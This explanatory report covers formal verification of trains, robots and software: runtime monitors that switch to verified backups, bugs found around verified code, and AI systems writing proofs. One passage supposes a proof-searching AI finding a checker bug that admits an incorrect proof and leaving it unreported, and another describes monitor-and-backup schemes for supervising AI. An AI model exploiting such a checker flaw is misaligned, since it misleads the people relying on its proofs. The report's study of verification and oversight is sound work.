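Collision avoidance was only the last safeguard. Three pilots from the helicopter's battalion told investigators they had assumed that staying at or below the published helicopter route heights would keep them clear of airliners. The FAA had not designed the routes to do that, so in terms of contracts between components, the pilots relied on a guarantee that the routes did not provide.

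### Speed limits that disappeared

A controller can also fail because it receives the wrong data. On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran on the Cambrian Coast line, part of the same Welsh network as Talerddig, without the temporary speed restrictions that should have slowed them near level crossings. There was no accident, but one train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. For someone at a crossing who can see 200 metres along the track, the higher speed cuts the warning time from 24 seconds to 9.

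RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) traces the loss to an automatic restart the night before. The radio block centre, which sends trains their movement authorities, stored temporary restrictions in memory that lost its contents whenever the software restarted. A separate system called GEST was supposed to resend the restrictions, but part of its software had failed, probably because of a corrupted database, and it didn't send them.

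The designers knew that GEST alone was not reliable enough, because the system had to meet the highest of four safety levels and GEST met only the second-lowest. So they required the signallers to compare the restrictions on GEST's screen with a printed list before trains could run again. But the part of the software that had failed was also responsible for updating the screen. The screen still showed the old restrictions, marked with green flags as if the radio block centre had received them, and the button to resume service became active.

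The check had to be independent of the upload to add much safety. When each fails once in 1,000 restarts, both fail together once in a million restarts if the failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if a single fault disables both.

RAIB found that neither of the documents specifying GEST explicitly required separate data paths for the upload and the screen. The designers required the screen to match the data in the radio block centre, but the relevant test didn't check whether signallers would receive a warning if the software failed. A French high-speed line that was also going to use GEST had changed its radio block centre to keep the restrictions during a restart. Reviewers of the Cambrian system relied on documents from before that change.

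RAIB describes how engineers specified, reviewed and tested the system, but does not describe a mathematical proof. A proof about braking would not have prevented the incident, because such a proof assumes that the movement authority is correct. A proof about GEST might have revealed the fault, but only if someone had specified that the screen must be correct even when part of the software fails.

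### Bugs around verified code

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for failures in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several computers. These systems don't control a physical process, but their proofs also depend on a model of their surroundings, in this case networks that may lose messages and disks that may stop halfway through a task.

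After more than eight months of reading and testing the code, they had found 16 bugs:

| Location of the bugs | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to its surroundings | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the network or the disk. Chapar relied on a reliable network, but sent its messages in a way that let the network lose or repeat them. A repeated message could replace new data with old data. Verdi deleted its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between could destroy both. Verdi could also crash in code generated from the verified program itself. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the program ran out of a type of memory that the proof didn't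 cover.

IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. If a user asks it to add 1 to a counter and the network repeats the message, the counter should still go up by only 1. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew the specification left this out and didn't consider it a bug.

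The most alarming fault was in a program that managed IronFleet's verification. It stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. It then reported success for any program, including one that asserted something false. None of the serious tool bugs was in the part that reasons about proofs. KeYmaera X's small kernel guards against faulty reasoning, such as that in the unsound earlier techniques Bohrer mentions, but it can't prevent another program from misreporting the result.

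### Where the proofs held

Fonseca and colleagues also searched the verified systems for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers keep their data consistent, and found none. These protocols are known to be hard to implement. The researchers counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of reports for four unverified systems, with at least one in each.

Verifying only a protocol's design leaves more room for error. Verdi uses a protocol called Raft, which has a formal specification. Even so, Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* reports faults in production software that uses Raft. (Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in such results.)

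The verified parts did so well partly because a failure there requires two matching mistakes. The program must violate the intended property, and the specification or verifier must have a fault that hides the violation. IronFleet's specification had a gap, but users still got the right results because the program had no corresponding bug.

Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a computer, provide similar evidence. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a verified compiler. The average was about 30 per compiler, so CompCert's total is good but not spectacular. The location of the bugs is more informative, because the testers found none in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but found some in the same stages of every other compiler.

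### Why the benefit is hard to measure

Dangerous failures are so rare that a clean record may be weak evidence. The proved software on Paris's Line 14 ran for about 25 years with no known bug. If similar software without a proof failed dangerously once a century on average, it would have a 78 per cent chance of running for 25 years without such a failure. That chance would fall to 5 per cent only after about 300 years.

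Developers who pay for a proof may also be more careful in other ways. RATP ran thousands of tests on Line 14's software, so its good record isn't due to proof alone. The survey by Huang and colleagues also has a selection problem, because they include only systems in use and so leave out projects that abandoned a proof. For commercial systems, they often had to rely on documents from the developers and interviews with them.

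Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing their bug counts for verified and unverified systems. They searched for bugs themselves in the verified systems, which were small prototypes. For the unverified systems, which had many more features and many users, they counted only bugs that people had already reported.

In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a reply to the study posted to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objects to the choice of comparison. Jones argues that researchers should compare proof with other ways of checking software to see which produces the most reliable software for the same resources. For example, the money for a proof could instead pay for more testers. A fair experiment would give several teams the same specification and budget, and have some use proof while the others use testing and review.

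Comparisons within a single project avoid some of these problems. When RATP used its PERF method, provers found dangerous bugs in software that had already passed the normal checks. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, each team wrote both verified and unverified code, and almost all the bugs the researchers found were outside the verified part. Both results favour proof, but neither answers Jones's question, because nobody spent the same amount on additional testing.

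## How can a running system detect that its model is wrong?

Near Talerddig, poor grip made the braking model wrong one evening, which no proof finished beforehand could have revealed. But a train measures its own speed and position, so its computer can compare them with the model's predictions. A program that does this during operation is called a runtime monitor. Conformance testing makes a similar comparison using recordings collected before deployment.

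Checking the safety property itself, which for the train is z ≤ m, is useless because by the time the check fails, the train has already passed its limit. Ordinary software can often abandon a faulty step and try something else, but Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a physical system can't go back in time.

Checking the proof's invariant, v² ≤ 2b(m − z), also comes too late. Suppose the train from the earlier proof, with b = A = 0.5 m/s² and ε = 1 s, is moving at 50 m/s with 2,550 metres left. It needs 2,500 metres to stop, so the invariant holds. If the controller then accelerates at full power for one second, the train has 2,499.75 metres left but needs 2,550.25 to stop. At the next check, the invariant is false, and the train will overshoot even under full braking.

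### A condition on two measurements

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, present a method that derives the right check from the verified model. The safety theorem covers every run of the model. If some run leads from the last measurement to the present one, the theorem therefore covers the step that the real train has just made. In dL, this condition is

⟨ctrl; plant⟩ (z = z⁺ and v = v⁺ and …).

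The angle brackets mean "after at least one run of". Plain letters stand for the previous measurement, and letters with a plus sign stand for the new one.

A train's computer can't easily evaluate a formula that contains a differential equation, so KeYmaera X simplifies the formula at design time. It turns a choice between two options into "or" and a test into a condition, and it replaces the equations of motion with their solution. The monitor is the remaining arithmetic, which the prover can't settle because its truth depends on the measurements. The train's computer can check it quickly with actual numbers because the slow work of eliminating quantifiers is already done.

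For the train, a⁺ is the acceleration that the controller chose and t⁺ is the time since the last measurement. The monitor requires all of the following:

- a⁺ = −b, or else "ok" held at the previous measurement and −b ≤ a⁺ ≤ A
- v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺
- z⁺ = z + vt⁺ + a⁺(t⁺)²/2
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, and neither speed is negative
- m and the other constants have not changed

Suppose again that the train is moving at 50 m/s with 2,550 metres left. The condition "ok" requires 2,600.5 metres, so the controller has to brake. Here are two possible measurements one second later:

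| | Model's prediction | Dry rails | Wet leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| Distance covered (m) | 49.75 | 49.75 | 49.8 |
| Monitor | | Passes | Fails |

On the leaves, the brakes delivered only 0.4 m/s². The model allows a controller to choose braking of 0.4 m/s² only when "ok" holds, and it did not hold here, so no run of the model matches this step. If the journey starts in a permitted state and every step passes this check, Mitsch and Platzer's theorem guarantees that the train is within its limit at each measurement.

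### Switching to a backup in time

Systems commonly respond to a failed check with the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s. It combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple verified backup, and a monitor that switches between them. Platzer describes ModelPlex monitors as similar, except that they come with a correctness proof and check the physics as well as the controller.

The monitor can check a controller's decision before it takes effect. Suppose new energy-saving software commands an acceleration of 0.3 m/s² with 2,550 metres left. The command fails the first requirement, so the monitor discards it and applies the brakes, and the train stops with 50 metres to spare. Because the bad command never reaches the motors, this kind of switch always preserves the invariant as long as the plant behaves as modelled.

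The 2,600.5-metre threshold switches control to the backup at the last safe moment. With any smaller threshold, the backup might take over too late to stop the train.

Engineers rarely have to design the backup separately. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which uses such monitors for machine learning, notes that to prove a controller always has a permitted action, one must already identify such an action. For the train, that action is full braking.

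Faults in the physics are harder to handle because the monitor can detect them only after they have had an effect. In the wet-leaves example, the alarm comes after one second, with 2,500.2 metres left. Braking at 0.4 m/s², the train needs another 3,075 metres to stop, so it overshoots by 575 metres. The backup can't prevent this because it uses the same brakes and its proof assumes the same b.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor. They assume that the real physics differs from the model by at most a fixed amount, and the monitor rejects any action that could break the invariant before the next check if the physics deviates within that limit. Without some such limit, they say, no method can guarantee safety, because the system might do anything between two measurements.

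Small deviations from the model leave more time to respond. In one simulation, a controller adjusts the flow into a water tank every two seconds. After four seconds it orders too much water, and the check on its decisions drains the tank instead. At 12 seconds, a small extra inflow begins that the model doesn't include. The full monitor detects it at 14 seconds, and draining the tank again keeps the water below the limit. A monitor that checked only the controller's decisions would have missed the extra inflow.

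### Sensor error and slow drift

Real measurements never satisfy the model's equations exactly, so a monitor without tolerances would raise constant false alarms. Engineers can add sensor errors and disturbances to the model, prove the expanded model safe and derive the monitor from it. The monitor then accepts a step if the model allows it for some true values that differ from the readings by no more than the sensors' error limits.

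Tolerances can hide real faults. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the measured change between two readings may be wrong by 0.2 m/s. On wet leaves, the train slows by 0.4 m/s each second instead of 0.5, and this difference is within the tolerance. A monitor that compares only the latest two readings might accept every step until the train overshoots.

Mitsch and Platzer solve this by carrying the limits forward from one measurement to the next. The first reading of 50 m/s means the true speed is at most 50.1. After three seconds of braking, the model predicts at most 48.6. If the sensor now reads 48.8, the true speed is at least 48.7, which contradicts the model, so the monitor raises an alarm.

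This still assumes that the sensor's error stays within its stated limit. A train that measures speed from wheel rotation may break that assumption when the wheels slide. If the wheels slow faster than the train does, the reading could fall by the expected 0.5 m/s each second and pass every check, while the train slows by only 0.4 m/s each second.

### VeriPhy: from the formula to machine code

The monitor is itself a program, and someone could make a mistake when writing it. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, present software that generates it automatically and proves each stage correct:

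1. The engineer proves the model safe in KeYmaera X and supplies an unverified controller.
2. VeriPhy builds a "sandbox" around that controller, with monitors and a verified backup, and proves the sandbox safe.
3. It replaces real numbers with pairs of 32-bit integers that enclose them. If rounding leaves a check on the controller undecided, the program uses the backup.
4. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the program into machine code.

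VeriPhy also rechecks the KeYmaera X proof with a separate program that Bohrer and colleagues verified in Isabelle/HOL. An error in KeYmaera X alone would therefore not let a false theorem through, although users still have to trust the solver for real arithmetic.

The tests used a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s and a control cycle of up to 0.22 seconds. It could travel 5.5 cm in one cycle, so the monitor let it keep driving only if the obstacle was at least that far away. One test controller was designed to speed up near the obstacle. The backup took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

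The check on the physics is looser than the one for our train. It requires only that the robot have enough room for the rest of the cycle, which is 2.5 centimetres at 25 cm/s with 0.1 seconds to go. The robot doesn't have to follow its equation exactly, so deviations that don't affect the safety argument don't cause false alarms. If the check fails, the program leaves its control loop and returns to the user's own code, which may try to stop the robot, but there is no proof that it will succeed.

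The guarantee also depends on the code users write to read the distance sensor and drive the motors. Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems and found that most of the bugs were in this kind of connecting code.

### Controllers that learn

A monitor checks a controller's actions regardless of how they were chosen, so it can also supervise a neural network. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) apply this to programs that learn by trial and error, using adaptive cruise control as an example. While the physics matches the model, the program may choose only actions that the monitor permits. They proved that under these conditions the program stays safe during and after training.

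Once the physics stops matching the model, the program may choose any action, because the list of permitted actions is known to be safe only in the model. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* describes a refined version in which the program earns a reward for reducing the gap between the model's predictions and the measurements. In their experiments, this quickly brought the program back to situations that the model covers. This result is encouraging but experimental, and the safety theorem doesn't apply until the program returns to those situations.

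They also describe a way to use several models at once. The program must satisfy the monitors of every model that the data have not yet ruled out. Suppose a train brakes at 0.5 m/s² in one model and 0.3 m/s² in another. At 50 m/s, the train must initially leave 4,167 metres for stopping. If a brake test measures 0.5 m/s², the program can drop the second model and leave only 2,500 metres. The method needs at least one of the models to be accurate, and leaves on the track could later make the discarded model accurate again.

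The monitors need positions and speeds as numbers. A program that drives from camera images would need another component to extract those numbers, and the proof would depend on that component's accuracy.

### The Autoware study

Ishii's study of Autoware shows how a monitor performs with software that was not written to be verified. Ishii proved two properties of a simplified vehicle. First, the vehicle stays within a narrow band around the arc to its next target point, and if it reaches that point, it does so at a permitted speed. Second, while the target is still ahead, there is always some sequence of accelerations that takes the vehicle there.

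The monitor then checked recordings of simulated drives along 163 routes in Tokyo's Shinjuku district. For each stretch of road, it tested whether the starting state and the software's steering and acceleration satisfied the model's conditions. About a tenth of the stretches failed the starting condition. These were the results for the rest, as percentages of all stretches, with tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s:

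| | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| No violation, reached target | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| No violation, missed target | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Violation, missed target | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| Violation, reached target | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The vehicle missed its target in at least five out of six cases with a violation, so most alarms were justified. But the result depends on the tolerances. When Ishii reduced the position tolerance to 5 centimetres, the share in the first row fell to 64 per cent in the simple simulator and 44 per cent in the detailed one.

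Ishii wrote the monitor by hand, following the ModelPlex approach, and ran it after the drives had finished. The monitor is fast enough to run in a moving car, but Ishii has not yet used it to trigger a backup. The proof does not cover collisions, because the model contains only the vehicle and its target.

### Dangers outside the model

A monitor can check only the variables that its model contains. Our train model has no variable for a car on a level crossing, so a train could pass every check until it hit the car. The model also has no variable for the sanders that failed at Talerddig. A monitor based on it could detect the resulting weak braking, but not the broken sanders while the train was still in the depot. Engineers can add variables, but they first have to think of the danger and find a way to measure it.

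The backup in most of these examples is to stop, which works for a train or a slow robot but not for an aircraft or a pacemaker. A backup for an aircraft or a pacemaker has to keep controlling the system, so it needs a safety proof for continued operation.

Guaranteed-safe AI and Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), both adopt monitors and backup controllers. The AI would run while its world model matched observations, and a backup would take over if they diverged. However, some of an AI's actions, such as giving advice, may be impossible to undo.

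World models that use probabilities also make divergence harder to detect. A dL model either allows a step or rules it out, so a single measurement can prove the model wrong. If a world model instead gives brakes a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each stop, one failure doesn't contradict it. Three failures in ten stops would be strong evidence against the model, since the chance of that under the model is about one in eight million if failures are independent, but the system would have that evidence only after the third failure.

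## How much work does a proof take, and how much of it can AI do?

A ModelPlex monitor comes from a model already proved safe, so engineers still have to do the proof. They have to write the model, write the specification, find the proof, and repair all three when the design changes. Until recently, finding the proof usually took the most time. AI now does much of that task, but the others still depend heavily on people.

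### What proofs used to cost

The best-documented example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the program that keeps a computer's other programs apart. Its verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 23 lines of proof for every line of code. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who did the work, gave a breakdown in 2009:

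| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Prototype and C code | 2.2 person-years |
| Proofs about seL4 itself | 11 person-years |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |

They expected a similar kernel to need only six person-years of proof, because the tools now existed.

The work needed to repair the proof after a code change varied widely. One new system call, which combined several existing ones, took a day to write and less than a person-week to verify. A change to how programs reply to each other's messages affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on.

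Other projects had lower ratios of proof to code. The proofs for the verified compiler CompCert, for example, are eight times as long as the program, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

The proof of the seL4 kernel has helped to protect far more code than it covers. In its HACMS programme, which began in 2012, the US military research agency DARPA put seL4 on an uncrewed Boeing helicopter to separate the flight controls from unverified software. Professional attackers who started with control of a non-critical part of the system could not reach the flight controls.

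Proofs about hybrid systems are usually shorter, but few people can write them. One step of the original ACAS X proof took more than 200 tactics. An expert needed three days to prove a model of a nuclear plant's coolant system by hand (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*).

### AI-written proofs in KeYmaera X

Kabra and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the expert's job. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X in a loop:

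1. GPT-5 analyses the model and describes what each player in the hybrid game controls.
2. It writes a tactic that is meant to prove the whole theorem.
3. KeYmaera X runs the tactic and reports where it fails.
4. GPT-5 summarises what it has learned so far, then returns to step 2.

The new program solved all five test problems, while KeYmaera X's existing automation solved none. When GPT-5 received a full list of its earlier tactics and their results instead of the summaries, it solved only two.

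The program had two rounds at each problem. A round consisted of four parallel attempts with a shared budget of $12, and ended as soon as one attempt succeeded. The last column is for a harder task, described below, with a budget of $10:

| Problem | Proof, round 1 | Proof, round 2 | Finding a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep predators and prey above minimum numbers | Failed at $12.0 | $3.6 | $2.8 |
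| Train with air resistance and air brakes | $7.0 | $5.2 | $5.5 |
| Chemical reaction that must not overheat | $2.0 | $3.7 | $0.7 |
| Coolant system | $6.9 | $5.8 | Failed at $10.0 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | $3.3 | $5.5 | $0.7 |

The coolant proof took 47 minutes in one round and 40 in the other.

The predator–prey problem shows what GPT-5 had to work out. A forest department must keep x prey and y predators above minimum numbers. It can add animals, but never knows how long it will have to wait for the next opportunity. Between these opportunities, the populations follow

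x′ = ax − bxy, y′ = dxy − gy.

Both rates are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b. Suppose this balance is 100 prey and 30 predators, and the forest has 80 prey and 25 predators. If the department adds 20 prey and 5 predators, the populations stay constant however long it has to wait.

To turn this idea into a proof, GPT-5 needed a loop invariant stating that each population lies between its minimum and its balance point. It also needed an unusual proof rule that lets the prover assume the populations are already in balance when it checks their rates of change. The ordinary comparison of rates fails because it requires the rate of change of x − g/d to be zero in every state, but with 80 prey and 25 predators, for example, the number of prey grows. The finished tactic has 49 lines.

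In the harder task, the program has to find a strategy and the starting conditions under which that strategy works, much as Platzer and Quesel worked out "ok" and "init" for the train. The user describes the desired strategy in English. The program works backwards from the goal, and GPT-5 guesses the conditions for the difficult steps, such as loops and differential equations. Z3 or KeYmaera X checks each guess. If a check fails, GPT-5 can try a more elaborate proof or return to an earlier guess.

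This worked for four of the five problems but failed for the coolant system, whose safe starting conditions form a long formula. People had supplied that formula for the proof task, but here the program had to find it. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-5, so they may be able to solve this problem too.

In a different test, Kabra and colleagues removed the initial planning step. The program produced verified strategies for three problems, but one was not the strategy the user had asked for. KeYmaera X couldn't detect the mismatch, and a stronger prover wouldn't have either, because the request was in English and the strategy was safe.

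### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can be very hard to find and easy to check. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, include this system among their examples:

- x₁′ = −x₁ + 4.5
- x₂′ = x₁ − x₂ − 3
- x₃′ = −0.5x₃
- x₄′ = −0.3x₄

The system settles at the point (4.5, 1.5, 0, 0). The AI's certificate is a sphere of radius 5 around that point. Every permitted starting state is within 3.2 of the point, and every unsafe state is at least 8.7 away. If u = x₁ − 4.5 and w = x₂ − 1.5, then u² + w² changes at the rate −u² − w² − (u − w)², which is never positive. The other two variables also shrink towards zero, so no trajectory can leave the sphere.

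BarrierBench contains 100 such problems with up to eight variables. In 68 of them, the AI must design a controller as well as a certificate. Given a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 problems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. Taheri and colleagues then divided the work between three AI agents. One looks for a similar problem that the program has already solved, another proposes a certificate, and a third tests it at 5,000 points before sending it to a solver such as Z3. If the certificate fails, the violated conditions and any counterexamples go back to the agent that proposed it. With this arrangement, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 problems and ChatGPT-4o solved 46.

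Some of the control problems give the controller a lot of power. In one example, it can act directly on all four variables with unlimited strength, whereas a train's controller has only an engine and brakes of limited strength. Users also have to trust more than they do with KeYmaera X, because the agent that runs the solver decides how to express the conditions and may replace functions such as sines with approximations. If it does this badly, the solver's answer will be correct for the conditions it was given but may be wrong for the original problem.

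### From random tests to proofs about software

AI has gone much further with ordinary software. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager" to guide it through the whole job. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs, produced with the verification firm Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

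The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Each test already specifies which part of a library to run. Claude's task was to prove that the program never crashes on any input, including those the tester never tries. An input of 64 megabytes has more than 500 million bits, so nobody could test every input of that size.

Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs to verify 123 open-source programs (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that random tests had missed.

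The guarantees have limits, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out:

- They cover 239 entry points into the libraries, not every way of using them.
- Inputs must be smaller than 64 megabytes.
- The proofs assume a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design that is much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs.

The processor limit may be temporary. AI models and human experts have together produced a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

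A more fundamental problem is that the property is narrow. A calculator can answer 5 to every question without ever crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about faults like this, which break the implicit rules for how software should work but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. To prove that software has no such faults, someone first has to state those rules explicitly.

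### Signal's encryption code

Google DeepMind announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) that AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal, down to the machine instructions. One of these protections is that an attacker who steals the current keys can't read past messages.

The technical report *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes the specifications under human guidance. Other agents then search for proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if the proof assistant Lean checks it against the approved specification. The system produced 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust.

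*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes accounts of a four-week project to verify the protocol with AI agents. Human experts reviewed every specification. The agents also audited the proof and selected 1 per cent of the codebase for a person to check. The agents found no new vulnerabilities, but when the researchers ran the system on old versions of Signal with known flaws, it identified the flaws.

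The proof covers a small program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one messages, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists what the proof leaves out: group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes.

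### Why an unreliable AI can write a proof

Language models make mistakes and may present them confidently. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this hardly matters for proofs, because a small checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. Lean's kernel, for example, checks every step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. People can therefore know that the conclusion follows without reading 6.5 million lines.

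The same applies to mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented a 13-million-line proof that Claude wrote in Lean in 11 days. The theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means.

Users still have to trust the checker. KeYmaera X accepts Z3's results about real arithmetic, and the tactic for the forest relies on them. The tactic also introduces the fact 1 = 1 in several steps, to get around a bug that makes KeYmaera X reject a valid step. That bug is harmless because it only blocks correct proofs. But a program that tries hundreds of tactics might also find a bug that lets an incorrect proof through, and that bug could go unreported.

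### What the checker can't judge

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs take less work, the bottleneck becomes the specification and the model. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but their examples are persuasive. A proof checker can't determine whether the model matches the real program or whether the specification expresses what people want.

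Researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little in common with Etcd's code. Such descriptions written by leading AI models scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

Another example starts with a deliberately false statement, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 45. An AI that translates mathematics into Lean translated the statement with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and anything can be proved from it, including 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The train model without brakes had a similar flaw, since its theorem was true only because the model left out the dangerous runs.

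A specification can also be true and sensible but too weak. The blog kirancodes discusses a verified compression program. One of the program's main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. OpenNET reports that Claude proved a stronger kind of claim about the Linux kernel's compression code, namely that the code follows the published standard for the file format.

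AI does better on small problems. A study summarised by ScienceToStartup found that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems in a benchmark, and 81.3 per cent also passed a stricter comparison. The problems are short programming exercises with known answers, and no such answers exist for a new machine.

Experts can miss gaps as well. In 2025, the company Succinct Labs announced a project to verify the core components of its virtual processor in Lean. Gunton later described what the proofs established, their known limitations and further gaps found since.

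### Which lessons about cost still hold?

The ratio of proof to code is no longer a useful guide to how much work a proof takes. The Signal proof is 250 times as long as the specifications and processor semantics it depends on, but the project took four weeks. The blockchain developer category.xyz reports that a proof about its fee system took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and expects it would now take less than one person-week with AI. It is also no longer true that every proof needs an expert.

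Repairing proofs should take less work for the same reason. This matters especially for proofs about compiled code, because even a new compiler version can change the machine instructions. An AI can search for a new proof each time they change. But if the specification has to change, someone must decide whether the new one still expresses what people want.

HACMS protected a large system with a small verified part, which saved proof work. That approach still makes sense, now because it reduces the amount of review. The Signal proof relies on 26,000 trusted lines, three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in them could make the theorem worthless.

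The mathematical limits on verification haven't changed either. GPT-5 solved the forest problem because the equations have a balance point. An AI may be better than people at finding such structure, but it can't find an invariant that doesn't exist, and no program can decide every question about hybrid systems.

How much work AI saves depends on how much of the work went into proofs. For seL4, the proofs took 11 person-years and the abstract specification took four person-months, so automating the proofs would have removed most of the work. Tolmach and Klaus write that the specification took years, but that is true only if it includes the prototype. For the coolant system, automation saves an expert three days, and someone still has to establish that the equations describe a real power plant. Similarly, someone has to find out how well a train brakes on wet leaves, and automating the proofs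 doesn't make a thousand test stops any faster.

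## Why does industry use so little hybrid-systems verification?

Companies already pay for formal methods to check software and circuits, which suggests that the labour of writing proofs is not the only obstacle to verifying cars and aircraft. If it were, AI would soon make such proofs routine. Railway suppliers use formal methods for train control, and Intel relied mainly on proof to check the part of its Core i7 processor that executes instructions. *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2016) reports that engineers have applied Astrée, a program that analyses code without running it, to the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340. Astrée can prove that software is free of errors such as division by zero.

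None of these proofs contains a differential equation. Proofs that do, such as those for ACAS X, have come mostly from university researchers.

### What practitioners report

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed 216 people over 20 months, half of whom had used formal methods as engineers or consultants. For most techniques, practical experience was about as common as experience from courses and laboratories, but few respondents had used formal methods for systems that change continuously. More respondents planned to reduce their use of models of such systems than to increase it.

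The survey probably overstates the use of formal methods in general, because Gleirscher and Marmsoler advertised it in specialist online groups and only 1 to 2 per cent of the people they may have reached replied. It could understate the use of continuous models, since most respondents were software and systems engineers, who may use such models less than control engineers do.

Zheng, Julien and colleagues (2014) surveyed specialists in cyber-physical systems for *Perceptions on the State of the Art in Verification and Validation*. They invited 82 researchers, received 25 responses and interviewed nine practitioners. Most respondents had used formal methods, but usually by applying general-purpose model checkers to small parts of a system. The most popular checkers, Spin, NuSMV and UPPAAL, can't analyse the software together with realistic physics. About 70 per cent agreed that the lack of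 a formal connection to models of physics was a key gap.

In 2020, Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol surveyed 130 experts in formal methods. About seven in ten said that engineers' lack of training limited industrial use, and many blamed academic tools that nobody maintains professionally. The respondents have a stake in formal methods, so they may be too ready to blame the engineers. The survey also covered formal methods in general, and a lack of training should hold back proofs about software too. Explaining why proofs about physical systems are so much rarer requires causes that affect them more.

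### Models that only a simulator can read

Car and aircraft companies often model the plant and controller in Simulink, a program for drawing block diagrams and simulating them. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems*, by Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues at Toyota, describes why such models are hard to verify. They may contain old code or components whose equations are hidden, and Simulink diagrams don't always come with a formal definition of what they mean. Engineers can still simulate such a model, but they need its equations to prove anything about it.

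Lookup tables are another obstacle to verification. Suppose engineers measure an engine's airflow at 20 speeds and 20 pressures, and the model interpolates between the measurements. The table has 19 × 19 = 361 cells, each with its own formula, so a hybrid automaton may need 361 modes. A second table of the same size with different inputs brings the number of combinations to 130,321. Simulation avoids this problem because it looks up only one cell at a time.

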